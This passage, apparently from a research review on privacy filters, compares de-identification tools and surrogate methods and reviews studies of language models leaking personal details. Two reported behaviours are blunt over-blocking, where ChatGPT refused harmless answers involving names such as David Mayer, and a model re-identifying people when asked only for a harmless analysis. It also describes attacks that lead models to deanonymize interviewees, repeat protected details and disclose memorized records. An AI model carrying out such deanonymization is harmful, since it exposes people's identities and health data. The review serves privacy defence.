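| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% | 52% | 28% |

Claude Haiku did about as well in Bahasa Malaysia as in English when the details were plainly written. Privacy Filter had the lowest rate on plainly written details in English but let through most of the oddly written ones in Bahasa Malaysia. Presidio's 28% in the last column is misleading because Presidio destroyed most of the text. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely the filtered wording matches the original, was 0.17 out of 1 in Bahasa Malaysia, compared with 0.92 for Claude Haiku.

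For implied details, the Malaysian results seem to contradict the American ones, since Presidio cut the re-identification rate from 35% to 2%. The way the researchers made the texts may explain this. The clues in their first versions were so weak that the attacker re-identified only 5% of people, so they rewrote 61 of the 100 texts by hand with stronger ones. These may also have been easier for the filters to find, for instance if they included the names of local places. In Bahasa Malaysia, the attacker re-identified only 7% of people from unfiltered texts with implied details, too few for a useful comparison.

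Filters can sometimes remove implied details, but the evidence for this is thin. There is stronger evidence that filters do worse on unusual writing. The average rate rose in the American test, and the rate rose for most filters in both languages in the Malaysian test.

### The Anthropic interviews

Nobody in these benchmarks was a real person with a public life. Linking anonymous records to real people used to require a specialist who could write a matching program or spend hours checking clues by hand, and language models have reduced that work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings released by Netflix. Given two slightly altered ratings, GPT-5 picked the right person out of 1,000 in 79% of cases, compared with 56–60% for the original hand-built method. Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at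 53%.

Interviews are a harder and more realistic test. Anthropic (2025) published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. The participants had agreed to publication, and the company had redacted some details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. Li tried to identify the work in those 24 and succeeded in six, or about 5% of the 125. Some of the six works were theses, which point to one person because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group.

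Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the scientists and judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it named no one for the other 22. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when the test was repeated. Scientists were easier to match than other workers.

None of these researchers had a list of the true names. They judged matches by how well the interview fitted a person's public record, so some matches may be wrong, and they may have missed other people who could be identified. The overall re-identification rate is low, but most participants had said little that appears anywhere else. The risk fell mainly on people who described distinctive public work.

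Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have understood it differently, since the interview script for the general workforce had assured them that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

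### Interviews with known answers

To measure re-identification success properly, Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews about AI at work, each based on a real person who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to a website about themselves. Reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. In a separate check, human judges couldn't tell the synthetic interviews from real ones.

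The five best of 15 model configurations each named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Three models named 15–28% without searching the web, so they must have relied on what they learned in training. Removing a person's web pages would not protect them from such a model. On average, the configurations named 51% of professors correctly and with high confidence, but only 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's research topic is more distinctive than an actor's list of credits.

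Wen and Li then took 143 interviews whose subject at least one model had already identified, and tested 12 configurations again after changing the text:

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks the names it recognises | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then a model paraphrases the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model picks out risky passages to remove | 2.64% | 35.1% |
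| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names barely helped, because a role, a project and a span of years can be enough to identify someone. Wen and Li report that after masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. That figure may be too low, because they also report 85.3% for a single model, Kimi K3. Both figures can be right only if the other 11 configurations identified nobody that Kimi K3 missed.

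The sample exaggerates the risk in another way, though, because it includes only people a model had already identified and over-represents those who were easiest to identify. Kimi K3 identified 97% of the sample before any masking but less than half of all 822 people. The 85.3% therefore shows how little masking protects people a model can already identify, but it doesn't show how many people a model can identify.

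False details were the most effective method per character changed, and they stopped every model from naming the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In other interviews, some models treated false details that contradicted the rest of the transcript as errors and still named the right person. False details would also be a poor choice for medical notes, because researchers need the facts to be true.

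Most patients are harder to find than these interviewees, who had chosen to publicise themselves. Hospital notes are also mainly about symptoms and treatment, which rarely appear online. But some patients have a public record. If a newspaper had profiled the lighthouse keeper, her occupation, age and daughter might be enough to link her to the note.

### Removing items and preventing inference

Filtering out listed identifiers is a bounded task. Each word either belongs to a listed category or doesn't, and annotators can mark the right answers in advance. Preventing readers from inferring a patient's identity is open-ended, because the risk depends on facts outside the text, such as how many retired lighthouse keepers live in the state, and those facts can change after the hospital releases the note.

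Krčo and colleagues' tests of an iterative anonymizer show how much harder this makes the task. In this method, one language model tries to guess personal details from a text and another rewrites the text to prevent the guesses. The researchers changed only the list of details that the system was supposed to protect:

| Details on the list | Plainly stated | Unusually written | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
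| The 15 kinds the attacker would look for | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| The standard list from Presidio | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With the right list, the system reduced the re-identification rate for plainly stated details to 2%. With Presidio's list, the rate was 56%, worse than with Presidio itself. The rewriting model was equally capable in both cases, but Presidio's list didn't tell it to treat details such as occupation or marital status as identifying. A hospital can't give a filter a complete list either, because it can't foresee every detail that could make a patient recognisable.

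Making the remaining details less precise can still lower the risk of re-identification. Changing "84, retired lighthouse keeper" to "in her 80s, retired" would put Margaret Oduya in a very large group, just as dropping the day and month of birth puts people in larger groups in Golle's table. But a researcher studying the effects of working by the sea could no longer use the note. Someone has to decide which details the research needs, and a filter that only checks words against a list can't do that.

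The same problem affects AI systems that withhold names. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. In 58% of the cases where a model then gave no name, it still described the person with details such as occupation, employer and field of research. A filter searching these replies for the person's name would have found nothing to remove, but a reader could probably have worked out who the person was.

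A model may identify someone without being asked to. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when asked only for a harmless analysis. They argue that privacy tests should measure which identities a system can infer, as well as what information it reads or discloses. A test of an output filter should therefore check whether, after the filter has removed every item on its list, a reader with web access could still identify someone from the reply as a whole.

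## What protects people when a filter misses something?

When a filter misses a name, a hospital can still protect the patient in two ways. It can replace the identifiers the filter did find with invented surrogates, so the missed name doesn't stand out, and it can limit who reads the notes. Limiting access probably protects patients more, because surrogates leave the real name in the text, where a determined attacker may be able to pick it out.

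### Hiding a missed name among invented ones

Suppose a filter finds every name, date and number in the lighthouse keeper's note except her daughter's first name. If the hospital uses labels, part of the result reads:

> [PATIENT], 84, retired lighthouse keeper, saw [DOCTOR] on [DATE]. Daughter Ruth ([PHONE]) reports two falls.

"Ruth" is obviously real, because the filter would otherwise have replaced it. With surrogates, the same passage might read:

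> Helen Marsh, 84, retired lighthouse keeper, saw Dr Pryce on 2 April 2024. Daughter Ruth (555-0193) reports two falls.

"Ruth" is still there, but a reader can't tell that it is the only real name. Researchers call this method "hiding in plain sight".

In *Hiding in plain sight* (2013), Carrell, Malin and colleagues pilot-tested the idea. Two people trained to extract information from medical charts and a specialist in health informatics read 81 filtered notes from cancer and family doctors. The surrogates concealed about 90% of the identifiers the filter missed. If that result held elsewhere, a filter with 94% recall would leave 6% of identifiers in the text but expose only about 0.6% of all identifiers.

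Carrell's group later ran a larger test with 200 documents from two health care organisations. Four readers searched aggressively for leaks, two of whom worked where the notes came from. On average, the four found 27% of the leaked identifiers, and only 37% of the items they flagged were real leaks. The two insiders found 32% of the leaks and the other two found 22%.

A trained model did much better than the human readers. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of a set of 800 released notes, trained a tagger on those notes, and ran it on the other half. A tagger trained this way tends to miss the same names as the hospital's filter, so the identifiers it failed to mark were likely to be real. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) call this a "parrot attack" in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*. The attack exposed 68% of the leaks,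 though almost half of the attacker's guesses were wrong.

The table applies these results to a filter that misses 50 of 1,000 identifiers, assuming that every leak is obvious when the hospital uses labels.

| Who is looking | Share of leaks they spot | Identifiers exposed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reader, if the hospital uses labels | 100% | 50 |
| Readers in the pilot | 10% | 5 |
| Readers in the larger test | 27% | 13 or 14 |
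| An attacker with a trained model | 68% | 34 |

Scaiano and colleagues based their risk estimates on the pilot's rate of one leak in ten. At the rates found in the later tests, the 0.35% risk in the earlier example would be about 0.9% for human readers and 2.4% for the trained model.

### Attacks by frequency and by memory

Surrogates might also reveal the real names by how often they appear. If a hospital always replaces "Smith" with the same invented surname, that surname will be unusually common in its files, and an attacker could guess that it stands for "Smith". *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on medical letters, court judgments, news and e-mails, using a public list of how common real names are. The frequencies identified nobody, and the only names the attack got right were ones that the filters had missed.

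In another of their tests, a language model saw a passage with one person's name replaced and had to choose the real name from ten candidates. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Text | Correct with surrogates | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Medical letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| Court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| News and other genres | 29.0% | 63.0% |

Maier and colleagues think the model memorized some of the judgments and news stories during training, and that false names made them harder to retrieve. The medical letters are not public, so they were probably not in its training data. Surrogates offer little lasting protection against this attack, because an attacker can replace every surrogate with a label and try again. For hospital notes, their main benefit is still concealing missed names.

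A hospital also can't use surrogates to make up for a poor filter. When Maier and colleagues required two detectors to agree before replacing anything in the e-mails, recall for people's names fell from 99.1% to 83.1%, and the number of real names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816. An attacker who compared the words around each name could then link 5.1% of mentions to the right person, up from 0.9%.

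### Why one fixed surrogate is a weakness

Tools that insert surrogates usually give a person the same invented name throughout a note, which keeps the text easy to follow. Osborne and colleagues point out that this can expose a single missed name. Suppose a note names a patient called Sandy seven times and the filter finds six of them. The six replacements could look like this:

| Method | Replacements | Most times one invented name appears |
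|---|---|---|
| Same name every time | Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara | 6 |
| New name every time | Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah, Lin | 1 |
| Markov chain | Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria | 3 |

If the filter gives each person one invented name, a reader who knows this and sees the patient called Sara six times and Sandy once can tell that Sandy is the real name. If the filter uses a new name every time, a single missed "Sandy" looks like all the other names, but if the filter misses it twice, it will be the only name that repeats.

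At each mention, the Markov chain method either keeps the previous surrogate or draws a new one, with equal probability. Some invented names therefore repeat, and in this example "Sandy" could appear up to three times without being the most frequent name. *BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the software also scatters the repeats through the note. Otherwise a real name in the middle of a run of Marias would be easy to notice.

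The researchers simulated missed identifiers in 3,617 documents from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, looking only at details that could identify a patient on their own, such as names and record numbers. They counted a document as leaking if it contained more missed identifiers of one kind than repeats of any single surrogate of that kind. With a single fixed surrogate, any miss counted as a leak.

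| Share of identifiers missed | Documents leaking, same surrogate | Documents leaking, Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 57.7% |

(The 2025 abstract gives the second miss rate as 0.5%, but the 2022 version gives 5%, which fits the rest of both papers.) The leak rates are high because each document contained an average of 388 of these identifiers. In the discharge summaries, a footer on every page repeated the patient's name and record number. A simple rule could remove those before surrogates are needed.

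Osborne and colleagues also cite another team's test on 400 discharge summaries, using a real tagger instead of simulated misses. Name leakage fell from 13.1% with random surrogates to 3.8% with the Markov chain method.

The simulation shows only that the method would defeat an attacker who counts names. Nobody tried to pick out the real names, and an attacker would have other clues. The software draws invented names from a public list, so a name that isn't on the list is probably real. That would leave Margaret Oduya less protected than a patient called Smith. The software also handles each note separately, so a missed name could be the only one that recurs across a patient's notes. Osborne and colleagues plan to let hospitals supply private lists, and they call for tests with human readers, parrot attacks and language models.

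### What surrogates can get wrong

An invented identity can match a real person by accident. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022), in *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, compared invented details for 169,964 Scottish patients with those of real patients from the same region. They found 94 possible matches, or 0.06%. Of these, 85 shared only a sex, date of birth and postcode, and three shared a first name, surname and date of birth. The risk is small, but a match could attach someone else's diagnosis to a real person.

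Surrogates can also cause errors in software that reads the notes. In Osborne and colleagues' tests, an older program that looked for genetic markers of disease found one in a psychiatry note after a surrogate changed "UAB ER" to "ACH ER". The program had apparently read "ER", the emergency room, as "estrogen receptor". A newer model, trained to tell whether a condition belonged to the patient or to someone else, did about equally well with all three methods.

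Labels are sometimes better for analysis. Maier and colleagues found that a program that sorted text into sections lost about twice as much accuracy with surrogates as with labels. They also found that surrogates worked much better for software that looks for names, because it didn't recognise labels as names.

Surrogates also leave the other details in a text unchanged, and those can reveal who it describes. Osborne and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program replaced names and other details with surrogates in descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3 recognised none of the celebrities at first, but after the researchers improved the prompt, it identified the person in 69% of the descriptions.

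### Controlling who can read the notes

Ford and colleagues argue that the risk of re-identification is very low if researchers can read de-identified notes only in a secure data environment, a computer system that the data holder controls. They compare this environment to a reference library, where people can read the books but can't take them home.

To misuse the notes, an attacker would first need an approved project, privacy training and an employer willing to sign an access agreement. The system can stop researchers from bringing in a second dataset, such as an electoral register, to match against the notes. Staff can audit what researchers do, check results before they leave the system, and withdraw access at any time. Researchers must usually report any identifier they come across, so the data holder can remove it and find out why the filter missed it.

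At CRIS, the London research database, a committee led by patients reviews every application. Researchers who want to read notes to develop software must state how much text they need, why they need it and how long they will keep it. More than 300 published papers have used software developed on CRIS notes.

Ford and colleagues express the risk as a product of three probabilities:

Risk = chance that the filter leaks an identifier × chance that an attacker recognises the leak × chance that the attacker gets access

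Ford and colleagues estimate the first at about 1–3%, based on the recall of the best filters, and the other two at close to zero. They also cite a review of published re-identification attacks on health data, which found only six, none involving clinical text. Only one of the six targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified 0.013% of the people. They know of no patient who has been re-identified or harmed through the sharing of UK health data. Meanwhile, keeping notes from researchers means losing medical knowledge, which one patient representative called an "atrocious waste".

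Two of their estimates are too optimistic. They base the chance that an attacker recognises a leak on Carrell's pilot and on the test in which physicians failed to recognise their own patients, but attackers in the later tests found 27% and 68% of leaks. The second estimate, 1–3%, is a rate per identifier, so the share of notes with at least one leak could be far higher. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because a successful attacker has little reason to announce the attack.

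Their conclusion still holds after these corrections because the third factor, the attacker's chance of getting access, can be very small. Suppose a filter misses 3% of identifiers and an attacker can recognise 68% of the misses. If the hospital publishes the notes, about 2% of all identifiers are exposed. If an attacker has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting access, the expected exposure falls to 0.002%. In this example, access control reduces the risk a thousandfold, while surrogates reduce it by less than a third.

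The argument therefore doesn't cover notes that leave the secure environment. Ford and colleagues know of no UK clinical text on the open internet, but note that organisations elsewhere have made collections such as MTSamples and MIMIC much more widely available. A US hospital can also sell or share de-identified notes, which privacy law no longer covers. Once others have copies, the hospital can't audit how they are used or correct a leak it discovers later.

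Some American institutions impose tighter controls than the law requires. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (Callahan, Ashley and colleagues, 2023), Stanford filters its notes, adds surrogates, and still classes the result as high-risk data. Researchers read the notes on a secure platform after completing privacy training. They must encrypt their laptops and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. The agreement can't stop a researcher from looking up a patient, but it gives Stanford a record of who had access and what they promised.

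### Surrogates in AI logs and live answers

An AI developer that stores users' conversations has much the same problem as a hospital with an archive of notes. The filter will miss some names, and the people who later study the logs rarely need the real ones. Surrogates suit these logs, as well as datasets prepared for release or for training other models. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends replacing identifiers instead of deleting them, partly because the data holder can then plausibly deny that any particular record is real. The developer should tell readers that the identifying details are invented, as Osborne and colleagues' software does in a notice at the top of every file.

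In a live answer, however, an invented name or number is a false statement. If a user asks an assistant for a clinic's telephone number and the output filter changes 555-0148 to 555-0193, the user may call a stranger or give up on reaching the clinic. A label or a plain statement that the assistant can't give the number would protect the same information without misleading the user.

A program can use surrogates during a conversation if it restores the real details before the user sees the answer. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, describes a program that does this on the user's own device:

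1. It finds personal details in the user's message and replaces them, so "Sarah Mitchell" becomes "Ashley Wise".
2. It stores the pairs of real and invented details in an encrypted file on the device.
3. It sends the altered message to the AI company's model.
4. It puts the real details back into the reply and shows it to the user.

The last step is hard because the model may shorten "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", so the program has to look for parts of names. But replacing every "Ashley" would turn Ashley County into Sarah County. The program therefore searches for parts of a name only when it can't find the full name in the reply. In a test with 1,124 synthetic queries, no surrogates remained in the answers.

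Restoring names also can't repair an answer that depended on a false detail. If someone asks for restaurants near their home and the program substitutes a different city, the recommendations will be useless. For such questions, Jathanna's program changes only the house number, by two to eight, so the AI company still learns roughly where the user is. If the message mentions a sensitive subject such as HIV or domestic violence, the program replaces the whole location, even though this makes the answer less useful. Jathanna measured how closely the altered queries resembled the originals, but not whether the model's answers were as good.

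This design protects users from the company that runs the model. It doesn't help when an output filter has to keep someone else's details from the user, because restoring them would reveal what the filter is meant to withhold. In that case, the filter should leave the details out or replace them with labels.

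## How well do these filters work on text that AI models write?

In a test by Ahrend and colleagues, the two best filters caught about 97% and 90% of the personal details that AI models had copied from a prompt into their replies. But the filter that caught 97% also flagged nearly every harmless reply from some of the models. The test also used only invented personal details. There is even less evidence on filtering details that models retrieve from documents or have memorized from their training data.

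### What six models repeated

Each trial began with a message that gave the model one invented detail, such as an email address, and said the scenario was fictional. The researchers then asked for the detail, despite the policy against repeating it. They ran 100 trials for each of 11 kinds of detail, once with a direct question and once with a prompt that told the model to think step by step and write out its reasoning. A reply counted as a leak if the exact detail appeared anywhere in it.

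| Model | Leaked, direct question | Leaked, visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3 | 65% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 99% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 77% |
| o3 | 17% | 64% |
| Average | 52% | 86% |

Leaks increased most for details that a model had protected when asked directly. Llama 3.3 leaked an email address in 1 of 100 direct trials but in all 100 trials with visible reasoning. Credit card numbers leaked least often, in 42% of the trials with visible reasoning, compared with 97% for names.

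The reasoning may not account for the whole increase, because the step-by-step prompt also told the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a "final answer" field, which the direct question did not. In a second experiment, on five models and six kinds of detail, the researchers varied how much the model could reason. Leakage was 39% with no reasoning, 57% with up to 138 tokens of reasoning and 67% with up to 1,035. For most models, leakage rose as soon as they could reason at all and then levelled off, but o3's rose gradually from almost zero to 57%.

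These rates don't measure how often models leak in ordinary use, because every trial included a request for the detail. The version of o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### How five filters compared

Ahrend and colleagues then ran five filters on the replies with visible reasoning:

- a set of patterns, such as an @ sign for email addresses
- a simple classifier that looks at which words and word pairs a reply contains
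- GLiNER2, a general-purpose tagger
- two language models acting as judges, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus

Each filter only had to detect whether a reply contained a leak. GLiNER2 and the judges were also given the kind of detail to look for. This task is easier than marking every identifier, which a hospital filter must do.

The researchers wanted a score that treats a leaked card number as worse than a leaked job title, so they calculated F1 for each kind of detail and took a weighted average:

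Risk-weighted F1 = sum of (weight × F1) / sum of weights

Names, sex, job titles and company names each have a weight of 1. Birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of network address each have a weight of 3. Credit card and Social Security numbers each have a weight of 9, so together they make up 18 of the 37 points, almost half the score.

| Filter | Recall, as published | Recall from the detailed counts | Risk-weighted F1 | Sensitive tokens left per 1,000 |
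|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41% | 39% | 63% | 25 |
| Simple classifier | 32% | 34% | 31% | 12 |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 97% | 84% | 1 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 49% | 68% | 20 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 90% | 74% | 2 |

The first recall column averages over the kinds of detail, while the second counts every leak equally. That explains the small differences between the columns, but not the large one for GLiNER2. The detailed results show that GLiNER2 missed only 161 of 5,697 leaks, and its risk-weighted F1 matches those results, so the published 56% is probably a mistake.

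The detailed counts support Ahrend and colleagues' conclusion that GLiNER2 was better than the Opus judge at finding the most dangerous leaks, but not their conclusion that the judge found more leaks overall. GLiNER2 caught all 410 Social Security numbers that the models leaked. The Opus judge missed 115, including every one that DeepSeek-R1 and o3 leaked, although its instructions listed Social Security numbers as high risk. Because of the weights, these misses lowered its score far more than missing 115 job titles would have.

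The patterns caught only 132 of the 410. They required a hyphen, and the invented numbers probably came in several formats. The researchers also wrote no patterns for names, sex, job titles or company names.

The Opus judge had more detailed instructions than the other judge, so the gap between them doesn't come only from the models. During development, a judge could also repeat its instructions and write long replies that might leak the sensitive detail again, so the researchers told the judges not to quote anything and to answer in a fixed format.

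### Would blocking every reply have worked as well?

Because 86% of the replies contained a leak, a filter could score well on this test by flagging almost everything. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows the score a filter would get if it blocked every reply.

| Model that wrote the replies | Patterns | GLiNER2 | Claude Opus as judge | Block every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
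| Llama 3.3 | 67.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Mixtral | 69.4% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 | 69.6% | 88.2% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| o3 | 67.4% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus | 42.1% | 66.8% | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 25.6% | 62.8% |

Blocking every reply would have averaged 79%, better than every real filter except GLiNER2. GLiNER2 came close to blocking every reply from some models. Its F1 scores imply that it flagged at least 250 of the 253 DeepSeek-R1 replies that leaked nothing, and all 70 such replies from Qwen3. Some of these replies may have contained placeholder numbers that looked like real ones, but blocking them would still have kept the answer from the user.

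The replies from o3 are a better test because 399 of the 1,100 contained no leak. GLiNER2 caught 95% of the leaks and wrongly flagged about 45 of the harmless replies, or 11%. That is good evidence that it can tell leaks from harmless replies, but an 11% false alarm rate would be far too high for an assistant that rarely leaks anything.

The ranking changed from model to model partly because the filters made different mistakes and partly because of the scoring. On Qwen3, the Opus judge caught 40 of the 44 leaked card numbers with no false alarms. GLiNER2 caught all 44 but also flagged the other 56 replies, so the judge scored higher.

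On DeepSeek-R1's replies, the ranking depended on a single leaked card number. The patterns caught it with no false alarms and received all nine points for that category. GLiNER2 also caught it but flagged nearly all the other replies, so it received almost none. Without that category, GLiNER2 would have scored 81% and the patterns 52%. Claude Opus never leaked a card number, and the researchers gave every filter a zero for that category, so no filter could score above 76% on Claude Opus's replies.

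Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning changes personal details into forms that filters don't recognise. That can't be the whole explanation, because they counted only exact copies as leaks, ignoring differences in capital letters and spaces. The length of the replies may also matter, since a number is easier to overlook in a long reply. But the Opus judge did well on Qwen3, whose replies in the direct trials were nearly as long as DeepSeek-R1's.

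A simpler filter might have caught all these leaks. Every one was an exact copy of something in the prompt, so a program could have marked the personal details in the prompt and searched the reply for them, much as the London filter CRIS searches for patients' recorded details. None of the five filters did this. This search would miss paraphrases, such as "born in the spring of 1939" for a full birth date, but the test didn't count those either.

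### Answers drawn from documents

Another test shows that a pattern filter can be very reliable for numbers but nearly useless for names. Li, Fan and Zhuang (*Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, 2026) built a system that searches documents and writes an answer from what it finds. They gave it 100 invented English documents, such as work emails and medical case notes, each containing one personal detail. A simulated attacker who knew a document's project name or case number asked for the detail in three ways and in five languages. The output filter looked for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identity numbers.

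None of the details in those 60 documents got through in any language, though with a sample that small, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 5%. The other 40 documents contained names and street addresses, which the filter had no patterns for. The system leaked the detail from 87.5% of them when the attacker asked in English, 77.5% in German, 75% in Arabic, 62.5% in Chinese and 42.5% in Swahili.

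The lower rates don't show that the filter works better in Swahili. A small language model translated the attacker's questions and often garbled the project names and case numbers, so the system was less likely to find the right document. The researchers also counted only exact copies as leaks, so they would have missed a name written in Arabic or Chinese characters. Only the difference between English and Swahili was clearly too large to be due to chance. The same model family did both the translating and the answering, so the results may not apply to other systems.

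When Li and colleagues added a language model that screened the questions first, leaks of names and addresses fell to zero in English, German and Chinese, but not in Arabic or Swahili. Every question in the test was an attack, so the results don't show how many ordinary questions this check would have blocked.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

A developer could block a list of names, but the filter would also block harmless answers about everyone who shares those names. In late 2024, users who asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" saw it stop partway through its reply, delete what it had written and show an error message, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Willison (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

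OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that several other names remained blocked.

Some of the names belonged to people who had complained about false statements by ChatGPT. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled a dispute with OpenAI after ChatGPT made up damaging claims about him. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, attributed the block to a fixed filter that OpenAI introduced after that dispute in 2023. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this explanation speculation, and Edwards defended his account in the comments.

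The rule applied to everyone named David Mayer. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher with a student of that name, whose request for help sorting a class list ChatGPT would have refused. The hospital program deid made the same kind of mistake with the nurses' abbreviation "MAE", but it removed only that word from the text researchers read, whereas ChatGPT withheld the whole answer from the user.

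The block also had gaps. It applied to the ChatGPT apps but not to the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. It also acted only once the name appeared, so a user could already have read the first part of the reply.

Unlike a list of names, a language model can take into account who is asking and why. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra to filter finished answers from AI agents that remember earlier sessions. The filter was given the task, the recipient and the kinds of information the recipient was allowed to see, but not the secrets themselves. It suppressed the disclosures that the test measured, but refusals on ordinary tasks increased. In one case, an answer counted as a disclosure only after the filter had edited it.

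The filter had an advantage over many real ones because someone had already listed what each recipient could see. A general assistant seldom has such a list.

### Details that models remember from training

Models can also disclose personal details that aren't in the prompt or the documents. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested this with three older open models whose training data included emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The emails contain many people's real contact details. The researchers held 200 ten-turn conversations in each setting and counted the email addresses and phone numbers each model disclosed.

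They counted a detail as a leak only if it wasn't already in the text the model was reading. In the main experiment, 29–53% of the apparent leaks were copied from the conversation, so a test without this rule would greatly overstate how much a model remembers from training.

In some settings, the system also looked up two Wikipedia passages before each reply. None of the passages contained the Enron contact details. In others, it cleared the earlier conversation before each turn. The table shows the average number of details disclosed per conversation:

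| Model | No passages, history cleared | No passages, history kept | With passages, history cleared | With passages, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

The Wikipedia passages reduced leakage by 74–83% when the system cleared the conversation history, but by only 26–38% when it kept the history, as chat assistants normally do. Randomly chosen passages gave most of the same benefit when the history was cleared, so most of it came from the extra text rather than its relevance. Keeping even one earlier turn brought leakage back to about the level with the full history. Testing privacy with one question per chat could therefore miss much of the leakage in longer chats.

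Some of the disclosed addresses may have been guesses, since many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com and a model that sees a name can often work out the address. The main findings held when Khaderi and colleagues excluded addresses that a model could have built this way. Whether the model remembered or guessed an address doesn't matter for an output filter, because the user receives a real person's contact details either way.

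All three are base models, which have no training in holding a conversation or refusing requests. The results show what such models can disclose, but they don't give a leak rate for current assistants.

### Can a medical model reveal a patient's diagnosis?

The clearest evidence on medical records comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 notes from 192 US family practices, with patients' names and other identifiers left in. They then gave the model some facts about a patient, asked it to write a note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

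The table shows how well the generated notes separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it, measured by AUC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect).

| What the attacker knew | Abortion | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age, sex and occupation | 51 | 58 | 53 |
| Public facts and the name | 61 | 55 | 57 |
| Public facts, the name and some medicines | 62 | 67 | 59 |
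| Details of the latest appointment | 91 | 82 | 74 |

The appointment details were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. A relative who saw a reminder letter could know all of these. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one long passage copied exactly from the patient's records, and the copied text came from nearly three different notes on average.

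The researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With appointment details, the average AUC was 22 points higher for patients in the training data than for the others, so the model was using what it had memorised. With public facts alone, there was no difference.

Several features of the study make the danger look greater than it would usually be. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses. The scores leave out the many generated notes that didn't mention the diagnosis being tested. About half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis, so a note that mentioned HIV, for example, was much more likely to be right than it would be among patients in general. The model also hadn't been trained further as a chat assistant, and such training might make it less likely to continue a patient's note word for word.

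Copied text also isn't always private. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. A filter that blocked everything copied from the training notes would therefore block a lot of harmless text.

The researchers didn't test an output filter, but the usual kind would do little against this attack. The attacker already knows the patient's name and birth date, so a filter that removes them from the reply would still leave the diagnosis the attacker wants. Removing every diagnosis would stop the leak but make a medical model useless.

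A hospital could instead remove identifiers from the notes before training, so the model has less chance to connect a name with a diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues say their results may overstate the risk for models trained on de-identified notes, but they didn't test such a model.

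## Which lessons hold for other kinds of sensitive output?

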